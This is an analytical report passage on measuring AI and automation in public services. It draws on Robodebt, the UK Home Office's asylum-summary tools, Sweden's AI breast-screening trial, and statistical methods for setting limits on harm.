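As the failure rate rises, customers can lose time before the company does, because they have to wait for each contact. If each wait is ten minutes, a 35% failure rate raises the average time a customer spends getting a problem solved from 27.5 minutes to 27.7, while the company still saves nearly three minutes of staff time per case.

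The calculation assumes that people keep trying until they get an answer, but many give up, and their failures are not counted. If the tool fails 35% of the time and half of the people it fails give up each time, 79 out of 100 customers eventually get their problem solved. A company that treats everybody who does not come back as a success would record 100 solved problems at 9.7 minutes each, compared with 15 minutes before.

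Repeat contacts, which many companies use as a check on quality, can mislead in the same way. Suppose 20% of contacts used to fail and every affected customer came back. If 35% now fail but only half of those customers come back, the repeat rate falls to 17.5% even though the service has become worse. Klarna reported a 25% drop in repeat issues after it introduced its assistant. The simplest explanation is that more people got their answer the first time, and there is no evidence that customers gave up instead. But in this example, the repeat rate would also fall by 25%, to 15%, if four in seven of the customers whose contacts failed stopped trying.

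The customers who give up, and so drop out of the figures, will often be those with the hardest problems. Software that answers simple questions well will fail mostly on complicated ones.

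## Faster official decisions and their legitimacy

A shopper who gets no help from Klarna's assistant can shop elsewhere, but a person whom the benefits office turns down cannot go to another one. She needs good reason to believe that the office decided fairly and lawfully, and a count of decisions does not show whether the office gave her that reason.

### Why people accept decisions against them

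Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about their dealings with the police and the courts. Their views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they had won. Because he interviewed the same people twice, Tyler could account for their earlier views of the police.

Procedural justice is psychologists' term for the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the result. In later work, Tyler grouped what people look for into four categories: a chance to tell their side, a neutral decision maker, respect, and signs that the authority is trying to do right by them.

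Experiments with scripts for treating people fairly have given mixed results. In randomly chosen roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, police officers followed a script that explained the test and invited drivers to comment. Those drivers thought better of the police than drivers who got the usual brisk treatment. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers who got the new treatment were less satisfied than the others. Fair treatment probably matters, but a script does not reliably provide it.

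Tyler measured whether people felt fairly treated, which is only part of legitimacy. An official who listens courteously and then applies an unlawful rule could do well under all four headings. People also need the official to have legal authority for the decision and to give reasons for it, since they can't argue against a refusal without knowing why it was made. If they think the decision is wrong, they need an effective way to appeal.

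### Fast refusals and slow reviews

Suppose an officer takes two hours over each refusal of a disability benefit. She reads the evidence for 70 minutes, talks to the claimant for 30 and spends 20 writing out her reasons. In an eight-hour day she can complete four refusals. If she drops the conversation and pastes in a standard paragraph instead of writing her reasons, she can complete nearly seven. Her output rises by 71%, but claimants no longer get to speak to her or receive reasons specific to their case.

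A count of closed cases doesn't reflect whether the officer is impartial or has legal authority. An officer who refuses everyone with a foreign surname closes cases at least as fast as a fair one.

Slow decisions are also unfair. Asylum seekers in Britain cannot normally work for at least the first year of their wait, so a thorough officer who takes three years may do more harm than a hasty one who takes three months. Appeals are much less useful when people wait years for a hearing.

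*Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*, from EIN, a British information service for immigration lawyers, gives an example. Since 2015, people refused some kinds of immigration permission have had to ask the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to review its own decision instead of appealing to a tribunal. The government presented these reviews as faster and cheaper, and promised an answer within 28 days. By 2025 the average wait was 185 days for applicants inside the country and 836 days for those in the scheme for EU citizens. Applicants had missed jobs and university places while they waited. Reviews of refusals at the border mostly met the 28-day limit, but inspectors had doubts about the quality of those decisions.

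### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme quickly issued huge numbers of debt notices without lawful authority. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme and the government put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme was meant to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. The government counted the money it expected to recover as savings and expanded the scheme in later budgets.

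Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year or a whole job. The scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights, a process known as income averaging, and compared the result with the benefits the person had received.

For example, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights, a total of A$6,500. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much every fortnight would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 over 13 fortnights. Averaging her income therefore gives her a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The method works for people with steady earnings, but many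 people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department asked the person by letter to explain the difference. If she couldn't find payslips from five years earlier, or never saw the letter, it used the average. The law required the department to establish that a debt existed, so the scheme reversed the burden of proof. Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, and by late 2016 the department was sending about that many letters a week.

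This would have looked like a success on a productivity measure. If the woman in the example had given up and paid, the department would have closed a case cheaply and recovered A$5,850.

Some people appealed and won. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings protected only the people who had appealed, and the department went on averaging other people's incomes for more than two years.

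The scheme ran until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, or roughly A$4,000 each. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

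The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its findings in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in his statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, Holmes describes how little interest officials showed in whether the scheme was lawful, how far they went to help ministers find savings, and how some dishonestly hid its lack of a legal basis. The report also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) on the law blog barnoldlaw. People could have taken complaints to either office.

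Robodebt used no AI, only simple automation to do averaging that a clerk could have done on a calculator. The harm came from an unlawful rule, the removal of the staff who used to check the results, and a savings figure that gave officials a reason not to ask questions. An AI system that read payslips and rang employers might have calculated the debts correctly, but it could also have sent out wrong debts in better-written notices.

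### Asylum decisions under pressure for numbers

The Home Office had good reason to speed up its asylum decisions. At the end of 2023, 97,787 cases were waiting for a first decision, and many of the applicants were living in hotels at public expense. By October 2025 the backlog had fallen to about 58,500. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, John Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that this progress had lowered the quality of decisions.

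Home Office assessors grade a sample of decisions from 1 to 5, and the target is for 75% to score 1 or 2. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated that 54% did. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. In 6% of the sample, the assessors found a serious error and thought the outcome was probably wrong. The share of satisfactory decisions had risen from 45% in 2023–24, so quality was recovering while the backlog fell. But the Home Office had met the 75% target in some quarters of 2019 and 2020, before the drive to clear the backlog.

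The pressure reduced applicants' chance to be heard. From 2023 the main asylum interview had a two-hour limit, which staff could extend by half an hour with permission. Inspectors found that some interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not explored facts that mattered. About four in five decision makers who answered the inspectors' survey said two hours was not enough. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed two and a half to three hours, and that interviews lasted two hours and one minute on average.

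Short interviews save less time than they appear to. The share of interviews that led to a further one rose from 2.1% before the time limit to 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. If a further interview takes two hours, the later rate adds about 21 minutes of interviewing per applicant. The Home Office had also lowered its recruitment standards and shortened its training, and annual staff turnover was 42%, so the limit is not the only cause of the increase.

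Of the 252 decision makers who answered, 211 said senior managers put quantity first, and five said they put quality first. In July 2025 managers raised the productivity targets again, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Home Office reviewers also withdrew some refusals before they reached a tribunal, and in 2024 about three-quarters of those withdrawn refusals were wrong or partly flawed.

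### The AI pilots

The Home Office tested two AI tools for asylum decisions between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search uses the department's policy notes to answer questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared decision makers who had each tool with others who did not.

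| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Main reservation | Specialists withdrew 9% of summaries as faulty | 5% of users surveyed were not confident in its accuracy |

The 32% reduction implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Staff logged their own times, but the comparison was between real cases, so they did not have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

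The evaluation also checked the quality of decisions, which most evaluations of AI in government have not done. Assessors graded a sample from both groups on the Home Office's usual scale. Similar proportions passed, and none of the faults they found involved the tools. The evaluation does not report the sample size, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

A more serious problem with the result for summaries is that technical specialists read every summary before a decision maker saw it and removed the faulty 9%. The finding that quality held up therefore applies to summaries that an expert had already checked. The evaluation does not report how long the checking took, so the 23 minutes saved by the decision maker may overstate the time saved by the department.

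Users were mostly positive about the summaries, but six of the 26 people who answered the survey (23%) were not fully confident in them, and 58% did not agree that they gave the right amount of information. Some complained that the summaries did not point to the relevant place in the transcript, a feature the designers had left out to keep the pilot simple. A decision maker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

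The evaluators asked decision makers in interviews whether the summaries had influenced them, and all said no, but people are not good judges of that. None of the evaluation's six questions concerned what applicants thought, and the Home Office did not tell applicants that it was using the tool.

### Applicants who cannot see the summary

The policy search tool reached every asylum decision maker by July 2025. The summaries followed on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible, Alex Norris (2026). He said that decision makers must read all the evidence in a case before deciding it, whatever the summary contains.

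That rule is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes were spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead. He may be overstating this, because a decision maker who returns to a case after some weeks could use the summary to refresh her memory and then read the transcript faster. But reading faster also means reading less carefully, unless the summary directs her to the right passages.

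The live summaries have not had the pilot's protection. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 of them, and 45 (22%) failed. Doubtful cases went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. This suggests a true failure rate of about 15% across all 203, still higher than the pilot's 9%. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, estimates that the 203 were about 0.3% of all the summaries the tool produced, though the Home Office has not disclosed the total.

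The two rates measure slightly different things. In the pilot, specialists could reject a summary because it left something out. According to Illingworth, a live summary fails only if the specialists find it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for consistency with the transcript. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot make it fail.

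Omissions are dangerous in asylum cases because so much depends on whether the applicant's story is consistent. Suppose a man tells his interviewer that the police detained him twice, but the summary mentions only one detention. A decision maker who relies on the summary may conclude that he invented the other. The man would spot the mistake at once if he read the summary, but applicants never see it, although they can correct the record of the interview.

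Applicants are also "not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims, as Norris's successor, Anna Turley, wrote in August 2026. In March of that year, three barristers had published a legal opinion on this, commissioned by the Open Rights Group. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* gives their reasoning. They argue that both tools write new text and can leave out facts that matter, and that a decision based on a faulty summary may rest on an error of fact. They also argue that fairness entitles the applicant to know about the AI and see what it wrote, because the stakes are so high and he is the person best placed to correct the summary. They consider the present practice "likely to be unlawful".

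This is advice to a group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tools, and only a court could settle the matter. The Home Office's defence is that trained caseworkers make every decision and use AI only to navigate the records. This defence would be strong if somebody confirmed that caseworkers read the transcripts in full. Quality assessors ask whether a decision maker considered all the evidence, but Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nothing requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against its source.

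The tools have not visibly sped up the system either. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the group calculated that monthly decisions after April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures do not show that the summaries slowed anyone down, because the backlog was smaller, leaving fewer cases to decide, and the average wait can rise when staff finish some very old cases. But applicants wait months, mostly in a queue, so cutting 23 minutes from the work on each case makes little difference to their wait unless the Home Office has enough staff to shorten the queue.

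The inspectors may look into the Home Office's AI asylum tools next. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED report that they have asked the Open Rights Group for information while they plan next year's inspections. In their last inspection, they found decision makers using Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office forbids. Managers said they had dealt with it, but staff with quotas to meet and access to a chatbot will be tempted to do it again.

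### What carers think of AI notes

The British public is wary of AI in government. In a survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and that public bodies should not use it (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

People make finer distinctions when they judge a particular use of AI. A survey experiment by Meers and colleagues asked carers in England to read about Alex, who has mobility problems and asks the council for help. A social worker visits for an hour, Alex becomes tearful, and the social worker waits before going on. The researchers randomly varied how the notes were made. In one version, the social worker typed them on a laptop. In another, AI software recorded the conversation and wrote a summary, which the social worker checked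 and corrected. In the third, she used the AI's summary without checking it.

The carers then rated the process on nine statements about its fairness, several of them close to Tyler's headings. The table shows six of the results, each the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alex could express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
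| Enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Treated Alex as more than a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |

Whether the AI summary was checked accounted for most of the difference in ratings. On six of the nine statements, typed notes and a checked AI summary showed no statistically significant difference. The checked summary was rated worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting no more information than necessary. Without checking, ratings fell on nearly every statement, including whether Alex could express themselves, although the conversation was the same in all three versions.

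Many of the written comments were similar to the barristers' argument about asylum. People who were open to the technology wanted Alex to consent to it, and some asked whether Alex would get a copy of the summary and could correct it. Even the most enthusiastic commenters did not want to remove the social worker. A few thought AI would be fairer because it has no bias. That is doubtful, since Google's Gemma understated women's needs when it summarised case notes.

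The carers knew whether the social worker had checked the summary because the researchers told them. A real client sees the same laptop but doesn't learn what happens afterwards. If the council sets a target for assessments per week, the social worker has a reason to skip the check, and the client can't find out unless a mistake affects the result. A council could therefore keep its clients' trust by promising checks that its social workers don't do.

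The experiment also kept the conversation at an hour, so it does not show what people would think of an AI summary with a longer conversation, or with a 35-minute one like those in Swindon. The participants came from an online panel that does not represent the public. About half cared for someone who had been assessed, but only a tenth had been assessed themselves.

The story ended before Alex learned the council's decision, so the ratings cannot show whether people would accept a refusal. Other research on procedural justice has found that people care most about procedure when the result goes against them. If that holds here, the gap between checked and unchecked notes would be wider among people the council had turned down.

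## Pairing each efficiency figure with a limit on harm

A second figure gives little protection if managers can miss it and carry on, as the Home Office did with its quality target for asylum decisions. A limit on harm is stricter, because the organisation agrees in advance to stop if harm increases by more than a stated amount.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the efficiency figure, such as minutes per assessment.
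2. Name what it could damage, and find a measure that would show the damage.
3. Decide before the launch how much worse that measure may get.
4. Stop, or return to the old way of working, if the measure passes the limit.

Taylor got as far as the second step with his ball inspectors, whose accuracy he checked before he tried to speed them up. The third and fourth steps need statistics, because a harm rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed.

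### Testing that something is not much worse

Suppose a council wants to shorten its assessments with an AI scribe but fears that social workers will miss risks such as falls. It measures the share of clients who go to hospital in an emergency within six months of their assessment, which is now 10%. It decides to accept a rise to 12% at most, and randomly assigns clients to the old process or the new one.

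The council then needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The new process passes if:

(new rate − old rate) + 1.96 × standard error < margin

The standard error measures how far the result could be off by chance. For two groups of n people each, it is:

√[(new rate × (1 − new rate) + old rate × (1 − old rate)) ÷ n]

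Adding 1.96 standard errors gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the worst result that the data leave plausible.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 100 go to hospital under the old process and 105 under the new one. The difference is 0.5 percentage points and the standard error is 1.36 points, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.5 + 1.96 × 1.36, or 3.2 points. That is above the margin of 2 points, so the new process fails the test. The table shows the same test with other numbers.

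| People in each group | Old rate | New rate | Plausible range for the difference, in points | Ordinary test | Test with a 2-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10% | 10.5% | −5.4 to +6.4 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% | −2.2 to +3.2 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 4,000 | 10% | 10.5% | −0.8 to +1.8 | No significant difference | Passes |
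| 10,000 | 10% | 11% | +0.2 to +1.8 | Significantly worse | Passes |

The ordinary test gives the same result in the first three rows, although the evidence differs greatly. A council with 200 people in each group could truthfully report "no significant difference" when the new process might be sending six more people in every hundred to hospital. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that having fewer participants makes an insignificant result more likely without making the groups any more alike. An organisation that wants to find no harm can therefore run a small trial. Without a sample size, outsiders cannot tell how large a drop in quality the Home Office's evaluation of its asylum tools rules out.

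Failing the test does not show that the new process is harmful either. In the first two rows, the council doesn't know yet, and it should extend the trial before buying the tool for everyone.

A single council may be unable to run a proper trial. If the scribe makes no difference, a trial with a 2-point margin needs about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing, and one with a 1-point margin needs about 14,000. Somerset's pilot had 20 practitioners. Councils using the same tool could pool their cases, or measure a more common harm, which they could detect with fewer people.

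### Choosing the margin

In the last row of the table, the new process is significantly worse and still passes. This is correct, because the council said in advance that it would accept a small loss. The result is therefore useful only if that margin was well chosen.

*Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) describes a trial that compared radiotherapy given during breast cancer surgery with the usual external radiotherapy. The new treatment would be accepted if its local recurrence rate after five years was no more than 2.5 percentage points higher. It passed, although 24 patients had a recurrence compared with 11 on the usual treatment. After a median follow-up of 8.6 years, the figures were 60 and 24, and the gap had grown to 3.2 points, which is above the limit. A council that stopped counting emergency admissions after six months could also miss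 harm that appears later.

Cuzick and Sasieni recommend that a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers set the margin beforehand, and that it be smaller when the harm is death. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, also wants the trial's protocol to state the margin and justify it on clinical as well as statistical grounds. For an AI scribe, that would mean asking clients how many extra emergencies would be too many. The finance team should not decide alone, because a wide margin makes it easier for the team to keep its savings.

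Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that small losses can add up when researchers test each new method against the last one. This problem matters more for AI than for most treatments because software changes often. If three updates in a row each raise emergency admissions by 1.5 points, each could pass against its predecessor with a 2-point margin, but admissions would end up 4.5 points higher. The council should therefore keep comparing each update with the process it started from.

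A tool also looks safe if people hardly use it. In the American trial of two AI scribes, physicians used the software in about a third of their visits. If a scribe caused 3 points more harm in those visits, the average across all visits would rise by only 1 point and stay within the limit. Axelsson notes that a badly run trial can benefit investigators who expect two methods to perform alike, so they should check that staff used the new one.

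### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast screening is a good example of an AI deployment with a limit on harm. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which catches more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of work. In the trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, AI software gave each woman's scans a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The readers could see the score and, on scans that scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious spots.

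The efficiency figure was the number of readings, and the danger was that a single reader would miss cancers. Counting the cancers found at screening would have been the quickest check, but some early growths never become dangerous, so a tool that flags many of them raises the count without helping anyone. Among the first 80,033 women, the AI group had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue (60, compared with 38).

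The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They are generally more dangerous than cancers found at screening. In earlier studies, about 20% to 30% of them had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan, so careless reading should increase their number.

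Interval cancers take two years to count, so the trial also had two faster ways to detect harm. The researchers monitored how many women the clinic called back for more tests, because a fall below the earlier level of 2.1% could mean that readers were missing cancers. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, and could have halted the trial if screening with AI was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5.

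| | Two readers, no AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings, first 80,033 women | 83,231 | 46,345 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues did not time the work, but estimated that this would have saved 4.6 months for one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for all 105,934 women, which supply the last three rows. Radiologists using AI found more of the cancers and raised no more false alarms.

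The limit was 20% more interval cancers than with two readers. The researchers chose it by weighing the lighter workload against the missed cancers, which is a judgment about values. At the rate in the group without AI, it would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range includes no change, so the trial does not show that AI prevents interval cancers. AI passed because the upper end of the range is below 20%, but it would have failed a 15% limit on the same data.

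The result is strong evidence for this way of using AI, in which radiologists decided whom to call back and at least one read every scan. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 women. Dropping those readings would have saved a lot more time and looked better on workload alone, but the trial did not test that.

It also tested one AI system, at one reading centre, where 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years of experience in breast imaging. The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of an AI model gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. This improvement also changes how many cancers get a second reader. When 12 NHS sites ran Google's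 mammography system on live cases without letting it affect care, the scans differed enough from the test data that the system's threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much. A clinic that adopts the method should keep counting interval cancers.

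### England's eight emergency indicators

England tried to balance its four-hour target in A&E with other measures in April 2011, when a set of eight clinical quality indicators officially replaced it. They were:

- total time in A&E
- time to initial assessment
- time to treatment
- the share of patients who left before anyone treated them
- the share who came back unplanned within a week
- the share admitted with certain conditions that hospitals can often treat without a stay
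- sign-off by a consultant
- patients' experience of the service

The Department of Health's *Performance management of NHS A&E services using the clinical quality indicators* (2011), a letter to NHS managers, gives thresholds for the first five.

| Group | Indicator | A hospital missed the threshold if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeliness | Total time in A&E | More than 5% of patients stayed over 4 hours |
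| Timeliness | Time to initial assessment | More than 5% waited over 15 minutes |
| Timeliness | Time to treatment | The median wait was over 60 minutes |
| Patient impact | Left without being seen | 5% or more left |
| Patient impact | Unplanned return | More than 5% returned |

To pass, a hospital had to meet at least one threshold in each group. The department also made the four-hour threshold compulsory, because it worried that waits would get longer in a year of reorganisation. Meeting that threshold automatically satisfied the timeliness group, leaving only one of the two patient impact thresholds to meet. A hospital could therefore pass even if its patients waited two hours for treatment and a tenth of them gave up and went home, as long as few of those who stayed had to come back.

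A hospital could pass while missing any one of the other indicators, but not the four-hour threshold. The department also took the four-hour figure from a weekly return, so it was the only indicator that could show managers how the previous week had gone. The others came from hospital statistics that the department published monthly, at first about four months late, and that it admitted had been of poor quality.

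The indicator closest to care, patients' experience of the service, had no threshold. West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust's *About Emergency Medicine Clinical Quality Indicators* lists it under the heading "not measured".

Some people expected this. At the launch, Jo Webber of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, told HSJ that "people will still be reporting their four hour waits". In *Intelligent use of indicators and targets to improve emergency care*, Matthew Cooke blames how the system used the indicators, though he had led their development and so had a reason to defend them. He says that regulators centrally monitored only total time, that fines for missing that target far outweighed any reward for other aspects of quality, and that managers asked why a patient had gone over four hours rather than what would have been best for her. The combination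 rule in the department's letter supports his account.

It is hard to say what the other indicators achieved. Cooke thought most of the apparent first-year improvement might have come from better record-keeping.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Improving Quality Indicators and System Metrics for Emergency Departments in England* (2019) defends the four-hour standard on the grounds that, without it, politicians and managers would have less reason to devote resources to emergency care. Alongside it, the college wanted measures that show where patients get stuck. One was the total delay across all admitted patients, which has no cut-off, so a 14-hour wait counts for much more than one of four hours and ten minutes. The college proposed 12 system measures and five quality measures, which is a lot for a manager to act on at once.

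Ministers later dropped the alternatives that the NHS had tested at 14 trusts, preferring to regulate trusts on four-hour and 12-hour waits, according to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England's A&E target review*. That pairing makes sense, because 12-hour waits show what happens to the patients a hospital neglects while it chases the four-hour figure. But NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, published in October 2025, sets a figure only for four-hour waits, requiring every trust to deal with at least 82% of patients within that time by March 2027. On 12-hour waits, trusts only have to do better than the year before, so an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

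### Speed and failure in software

Software teams have a simpler pairing. DORA, a research programme now at Google, popularised four measures of how well a team delivers software. The two speed measures are how often the team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to reach users. The other two are the share of releases that cause a fault needing urgent repair and how long the team takes to recover.

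Pairing delivery speed with stability has been useful for judging AI. DORA's 2024 survey linked greater use of AI with slightly slower delivery and more instability. By 2025, greater use was linked with faster delivery, but still with more instability. A company that looked only at speed in 2025 would have seen a straightforward success. These correlations in survey answers don't show that AI caused the instability, but they give a team good reason to check its own stability.

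The failure rate has a weakness, because the number of releases is part of both figures. Suppose a team makes 100 releases a month and 10 of them cause faults, a failure rate of 10%. If it splits every release in two and the same 10 faults occur, it makes 200 releases with a failure rate of 5%. Both figures improve, but users are no better off. A constant failure rate can also hide a rise in the number of faults, as it can with reverted pull requests. A limit on the number of faults, or on hours of disruption a month, avoids both problems.

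### Balanced scorecards

In 1992 Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the balanced scorecard, a short set of measures that covers customers, internal processes, and innovation and learning as well as finance. Many firms adopted it, but the evidence that it changes decisions is mixed.

Davis and Albright (2004) compared branches of one American bank and found that those using a scorecard did better financially than those without one. This suggests that attention to customers and processes can improve financial results, but because the study measured financial performance, it doesn't show that customers were better off.

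Two other studies found that managers do not use all the measures they are given. Lipe and Salterio (2000) asked business students to act as senior managers and evaluate two divisions of a clothing firm. Some measures appeared on both divisions' scorecards and others on only one. The students' ratings depended only on the shared measures, probably because those were easier to compare. A hospital and a benefits office could both report hours saved by AI, but the best measure of harm would differ between them, so an executive comparing the two might look only at the hours.

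Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied a financial services firm that based branch managers' bonuses on a scorecard and let supervisors decide how much each measure counted. Supervisors gave most weight to financial results and ignored some measures that predicted future performance. Many branch managers complained of favouritism, and the firm eventually went back to basing bonuses on revenue alone.

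A limit on harm is less prone to this problem because nobody has to weigh it against anything. In a scorecard, a large enough gain in revenue can make up for a fall in customer satisfaction, but in the Swedish trial no reduction in readings could have made up for 20% more interval cancers. An organisation that would have to stop for any of 17 reasons will soon find ways not to, so this approach only works with one or two limits.

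### Harms outside the limit

A limit on harm protects people only from the harms it measures. The council might learn from its count of emergency admissions that social workers were missing falls, but not that clients felt rushed or never mentioned that they were lonely. Even a well-chosen measure can leave people out. England's indicator for time to initial assessment covered only patients who arrived by ambulance, so a hospital could meet it while people who had walked in with chest pain waited far longer.

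Staff can also game the measure of harm, especially if they control the records. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine wanted to abandon measures that start timing when a doctor decides to admit a patient, because managers spent so much time working out when that decision had happened. A council that set a maximum level of complaints about AI-written assessments could stay below it by making complaints harder to file. The count of interval cancers is much harder to game, since these cancers are diagnosed later, often by doctors who had nothing to do with the screening.

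The NHS now has an efficiency aim for AI scribes without a matching limit on harm. In its planning framework, NHS England tells the local bodies that fund general practice to make sure the time scribes free up "is used to see additional patients". The framework's success measures for general practice are same-day appointments for urgent cases and patients' experience of getting access. More appointments should improve both, even if the consultations get worse.

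## Review of samples, users' reports and staff discretion

An experienced social worker reading a case file can notice a problem that no limit on harm measures, such as an assessment that mentions a client's fall in one paragraph and calls her steady on her feet in another. Clients also notice things that are never recorded in the file. Some organisations have used what staff and clients notice to judge work without counting output, and some have stopped judging staff by output at all.

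### Reading a random sample of files

Reviewers should read files picked at random, because complaints bring them the worst cases and staff who choose their own examples will choose good ones. They also need to read enough files. If a council reads 30 randomly picked AI-drafted assessments and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 10%, because at that rate about 4% of random samples of 30 would contain none.

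Comparing two ways of working takes many more files. Suppose 5% of handwritten assessments contain a serious error, and the council fears that AI drafts raise this to 10%. The number of files it needs from each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the council an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 files in each group. The table shows the sample size for other error rates and the review time at 45 minutes a file.

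| Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Files in each group | Review time for both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15% | 140 | 210 hours |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 645 hours |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 | 3,300 hours |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 | 1,640 hours |

If a council expects AI to save its 100 social workers 700 hours a week, the 645-hour review would take up less than one week's saving. A council with ten social workers might not write 860 assessments in a year, so it would have to share the work with other councils.

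The Home Office piloted AI interview summaries on 334 asylum cases, with 95 more for comparison. Even if assessors had graded every case, they would have had less than an even chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 10%. Detecting a decline in quality was harder in practice because only about half of asylum decisions met the Home Office's standard in those years. From that baseline, the pilot could reliably have detected only a fall of at least about 16 percentage points in the share of decisions meeting the standard. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants, and recommended a larger evaluation after the launch.

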